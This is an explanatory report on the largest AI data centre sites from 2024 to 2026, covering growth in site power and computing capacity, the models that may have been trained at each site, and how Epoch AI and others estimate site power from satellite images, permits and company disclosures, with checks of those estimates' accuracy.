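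Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Epoch AI's later dates put New Carlisle first, by about three months in facility power and a few weeks in IT power.

### Growth in the largest site

The power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every 13 months between 2019 and 2025, a growth rate of 1.9 times a year, according to data from Pilz and colleagues. Since mid-2024, the record power for a single site has doubled every 10 months, or grown 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI.

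Some of the apparent acceleration could come from Epoch AI's looser definition of a site, which doesn't require that the buildings can work on the same training job. The period since mid-2024 also covers fewer than three doublings, so a revised estimate for one site could shift the rate noticeably.

The computing capacity of the largest site has grown faster than its power, doubling every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3 times a year, against 2.3 times for power, so computing per megawatt has improved about 40% a year. If that continues, a site's power will become a less reliable guide to its computing capacity. Hyperion's planned first phase has only a third more power than Colossus 2 has now, but 2.8 times the computing capacity, because Epoch AI expects it to use a later generation of chips.

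In June 2026, Epoch AI's list of past record holders put Prometheus first, with 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. Epoch AI's October record lowers that figure to 419,000 because the tents it had counted were not yet running. The earlier comparison of Prometheus with Project Osmium should therefore be about 2.7 to one, not five to one. The correction makes little difference to the growth rate, because New Carlisle had 686,000 at the time and would have held the record instead.

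### Which models came from these sites

Epoch AI lists the companies that use each site but doesn't list any released model as trained there in its site records. Anthropic, xAI and the AI coding software company Cursor use Colossus 2. OpenAI is the user at Abilene and Anthropic at New Carlisle, and each could be training models, running experiments or answering customers' requests there.

Prometheus is the one partial exception. Measured AI reports that Meta has identified it as the training site for Llama and for Llama's successor, the Muse family of models. The Llama claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's dates, since Meta had finished training Llama 4 before the first Prometheus building started up. The claim may refer to older buildings on the Beech Road campus. Muse is recent enough to fit the dates, but Measured AI is a secondary source and doesn't say how much of the site any Muse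 model used.

Without a documented training run at Colossus 2, the site's capacity only sets an upper limit on the size of a run there. Its 1,475,000 H100-equivalents could deliver the 246 million H100-hours estimated for Grok 4 in a week. Spread over 100 days, the same run would need about 102,500 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the site, and 87 MW of IT power at 845 W each. At Colossus 1, which has mostly older chips, it would need about 126 MW. A run of Grok 4's size would therefore use a small part of a gigawatt site, and nothing visible from outside would show that it was taking place.

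Training on all of Colossus 2 for 100 days would take about 3.5 billion H100-hours. At the average speed Meta reported for Llama 3, that is roughly 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 14 times the estimate for Grok 4 at the same speed. xAI would first have to move its other users off the site, including Anthropic, which pays for capacity there.

A training run can also use several sites. Microsoft is linking its Fairwater campuses through a dedicated long-distance network so that they can work together. Google does the same in the Midwest, and Measured AI reports that Gemini training can span data centres in Ohio, Iowa and Nebraska. According to Epoch AI's data, Anthropic has at least two Amazon campuses besides New Carlisle, but nobody has reported a training run across them.

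## How outside observers found and measured the sites, 2024 to 2026

Most of the power figures for Colossus, Abilene and the other large campuses come from a public database from Epoch AI. It opened on 4 November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025). A year later it covered 96 sites, including some in China and Malaysia, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters relied mainly on company statements and press reports. The newer one also uses satellite images and permits, so it can give a power figure for a site whose owner has published none.

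The estimates are usually accurate enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 200 MW one. They work best for large, recent sites with outdoor cooling equipment and are much less informative about other sites.

### Finding a site

The search nearly always starts with a tip. Epoch AI collects tips from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Its researchers first heard of Amazon's Mississippi data centres from the New York Times. They knew some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county until they found long buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

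While looking for parts of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, the researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres they hadn't known about. When images alone don't locate a site, they use AI tools to search for documents such as permits, which often give the street address. Applications for air quality permits can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

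The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that even very large data centres may look too generic for an analyst to pick out without already knowing the location. The Mississippi search is consistent with this, since the researchers knew the county, the owner and what the owner's buildings look like. An unannounced site with an unfamiliar design would be much harder to find. However, a project of several hundred megawatts needs land, permits and a grid connection, so the local press usually reports on it before long.

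### Recognising a data centre from above

A data hall is a big, flat-roofed building, and so is a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for a combination of three things around it:

- cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof
- backup generators, usually a row of identical long boxes along a wall, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks
- a substation, which in the US is usually a grey slab with boxes and cables on it

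A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The signs also vary by country. Chinese substations are often indoors, as are some in the United Arab Emirates, partly because of the heat. A substation next to a data centre may also serve other customers, and the power plant that supplies the data centre may be outside the image.

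These features show that a site is a data centre, but not what its computers are for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with a future treaty, considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch AI therefore also uses other evidence, such as company statements and permits, and concentrates on sites so large and recent that they are less likely to be for ordinary cloud computing. This approach works less well for Meta's converted buildings, which looked from above like the cloud data centres they had been.

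The European Sentinel-2 satellite provides free, frequent images with 10-metre pixels, enough to date land clearing and roof completion. Analysts need pixels of about 50 cm to tell a generator from a chiller, and 30 cm or less to count the fans on a chiller. Recent commercial images that sharp cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so even a well-studied site may have only a few. Colossus 2 had five in its record in August 2026.

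A finished building may also be empty for months. At Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, yet a month later Oracle said that only 200 MW was running, the capacity of buildings 1 and 2. Analysts therefore look for signs of activity, such as the coloured fan smears and vapour at Huawei's Horinger campus. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites cars parked at the entrances and coloured smears on many of the fans as evidence that two buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* relies on visible steam. None of these signs shows how hard the computers are working.

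Thermal images could help distinguish working data centres from offices and factories. A working data centre should stay in a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly, whereas the others cool down after hours. The company SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be sharp enough to show useful detail on buildings.

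### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment has to be able to remove at least as much heat as its IT equipment can produce. Epoch AI uses this to work backwards from the equipment to the power:

1. Identify the type of equipment, because a cooling tower, an air-cooled chiller and an air-cooled condenser of the same size remove very different amounts of heat.
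2. Count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of the unit.
3. Estimate the capacity of one unit with a regression, a formula fitted to known examples. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products, with separate ones for chillers and towers.
4. Multiply by the number of units and divide by the "cooling overhead", which allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting.

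Written out, the calculation is:

> IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead must be more than 1, because the cooling plant also removes heat that doesn't come from the computers, but less than the peak PUE, because facility power includes the cooling plant's electricity.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the third step. It has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and each fan is 5.5 metres across. From those numbers the regression gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document for the site gives the towers' nominal water flow, 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry rates towers in "cooling tower tons", each equal to 3 gallons a minute and 4,396 W of heat, so the permit implies:

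> 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
>
> 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, although one comes from a picture and the other from a document.

The match is for cooling capacity, though, not the building's power. With Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW would correspond to between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building on the site and does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for hotter chips than the ones it installed first. A count of towers would have overstated this building's IT power by a factor of more than two, so cooling capacity is better treated as a ceiling on a site's power.

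### How far off the estimates are

The same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on fan speed, temperature and other operating conditions that images don't show. According to the specifications, Epoch AI's regression estimates could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another estimate of a site's power, such as one based on chip counts, the cooling model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it. In two cases Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exactly right. But after larger errors at first, it had adjusted the model partly to fit these reference values, so the range probably overstates the model's accuracy. The separate finding that 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 is safer to use for a new site, and chip counts remain the better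 method where they exist.

Abilene shows how several weak estimates can support each other. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's facility power, some based on reported capacities and others on its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this is 105 MW of IT power. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that six buildings had 618 MW, or 103 MW each, which is within 2% of Epoch AI's figure.

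That is a good result but a weak test, because Crusoe, the campus developer, had already reported 103 MW per building, which gave Epoch AI the answer or something close to it. The spread of the six estimates is more informative, since an analyst who had only the highest one would have overestimated the building's power by about 30%.

The worst published error was at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook the equipment beside the first building for cooling towers, and the tower formula gave 1.5 GW. The equipment was air-cooled condensers, which move much less heat because they don't evaporate water. Epoch AI now puts the building at 369 MW of IT power, or 443 MW of facility power, so the first estimate was three to four times too high. The researchers noticed because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error of the same kind might have passed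 unnoticed. The error figures above assume that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. The current Epoch AI record for Fairwater doesn't list the cooling model among its main inputs.

Computing capacity is harder to estimate than power. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who later led the work on *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. This is mostly true of the chips' number and type. When a company doesn't name its chips, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner had bought by the previous quarter, then divides the site's power by the power per chip to estimate the number. According to its *AI data centers updates*, on 6 November 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumption about the chips at Huawei's Wuhu campus and cut its capacity estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents,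 while its power estimate went from 199 to 197 MW.

### Comparisons with what owners disclosed

No independent group appears to have published a blind test of Epoch AI's power estimates, in which sites are estimated first and the results are then compared with metered power. The closest substitute is a case in which an owner disclosed figures after Epoch AI had published its estimate.

When Musk claimed a gigawatt at Colossus 2 in January 2026, Epoch AI's satellite image showed cooling for about 350 MW, Tom's Hardware reported. SpaceX's S-1 filing, published months later, described everything beyond the first two clusters and their 430 MW of "compute power" as the next phase, so the site can't have been running at a gigawatt in January. The filing doesn't confirm the exact 350 MW figure, but it does show that an outside estimate from one image was much closer to the site's actual size than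 Musk's claim.

Two other comparisons at Colossus 2 are numerical. Both use Epoch AI's reading of "compute power" as server power.

| Date | IT power the cooling could support | IT power from the S-1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 200 MW | 239 MW | 84% |
| June 2026 | 850 MW | 946 MW | 90% |

Both cooling estimates are lower than the filing's figures. If "compute power" already included the switches and storage, the ratios would be 95% and 102%. Epoch AI published these comparisons in a record it updated after the filing, so they are weaker evidence than the January estimate.

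Forecasts have been less accurate than measurements. At the database's launch, Epoch AI predicted when five campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. The last column gives the dates implied by the estimates it made a year later.

| Campus | Forecast in November 2025 | Estimate in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
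| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | not reached (763 MW) |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | July 2027 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five were late, three by two to four months and another by 14 months. Construction delays explain some of this, such as the late gas plant that held up Meta's tents. Epoch AI's own corrections also explain some of it. At Prometheus, it later removed five buildings it had wrongly counted.

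### The Federation of American Scientists' two cases

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy research group that has long analysed images of nuclear sites, applied the same methods to two data centres. The study isn't fully independent of Epoch AI, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's images as a research fellow. The author is also a trained imagery analyst and explains how they read each image in more detail than Epoch AI does.

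The developer Khazna planned a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in all. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards on the site, with nothing to suggest what they were for. Khazna announced on 15 October that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirms it. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

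Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". But its schedule also slipped. The company first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the initial phase in its April release. Anyone who relied on the first date would have counted 100 MW of capacity more than a year too early.

The other case is Colossus 1. The Memphis utility had published the capacity of one new substation, 150 MW. A later image showed another of about the same size, so the study inferred another 150 MW, which matched the utility's figures. But the utility had announced the second 150 MW in May 2025, five months before the date of the image, so the inference only confirmed a figure that was already public. The study also reports that estimates for the site using Epoch AI's method ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. Almost any reasonable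 guess about a site known to have 200,000 chips would fall within that range.

Satellite images were more useful for checking the turbines. One from October 2025 shows 12, within the limit of 15 in xAI's permit. Satellites are most reliable for counting large outdoor objects, and the photographs and thermal images from the spring had also worked because the turbines are large and outdoors.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used a machine-learning model instead of counting equipment. It fitted the model to data centres of known capacity, then used it to estimate unknown capacities from floor area, local climate and other features. Floor area correlates well with power across ordinary large data centres, but it would be a poor guide to the sites compared here, since the building at Colossus 1 had the same floor area at 35 MW as at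 340 MW.

### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI includes sites expected to reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Planned sites count only once construction has started. Of the clusters described above that predate Colossus 1, only the Llama 4 cluster would have met that threshold alone. Microsoft's Project Osmium is in the database because the whole campus grew to 190 MW.

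Observers have many more candidates to sort through below the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce an AI treaty, considers a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents and a continuous draw of about 10 MW. The electricity supplier would see the load, but it wouldn't stand out, because an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW. That range is probably too low, since it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents drawing 1 MW would also resemble a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

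The method can fail even at large sites. Epoch AI says its cooling model can't handle Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans, so the power figure for New Carlisle depends on permits and Amazon's statement about the number of chips. Without that statement, outsiders would have had much less to go on in estimating the site's power. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less practical as racks use more power.

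The database's share of the world's AI computing capacity has grown quickly:

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of global capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | at least 96 | 46% (90% interval: 30% to 79%) |

The interval is wide because the total is estimated from chip sales. Epoch AI's best guess is that slightly more than half of the world's AI computing capacity is elsewhere, though not all of that share has necessarily escaped detection.

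By design, Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that began operating before 2024 and sites too small to qualify, whether or not their locations are known. The older sites can still matter because owners can replace the original chips, which were fewer and slower, with new ones. Meta did this for Llama 4, and nobody has publicly identified which buildings hold that cluster.

Nobody has published how much of the missing share comes from old sites, small sites, and large new sites that Epoch AI has not found. Epoch AI has probably missed the fewest new sites among the very largest campuses. In *Largest AI Data Center*, it says it believes its data include most of the sites that have held or will hold the record for computing capacity between 2024 and 2028. Coverage is less certain for sites just below the top, particularly outside the United States. DayOne Nusajaya, a Malaysian campus, ranked fifth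 in the world by IT power in November 2026, at 473 MW, but a year earlier the database had covered no site outside the United States.
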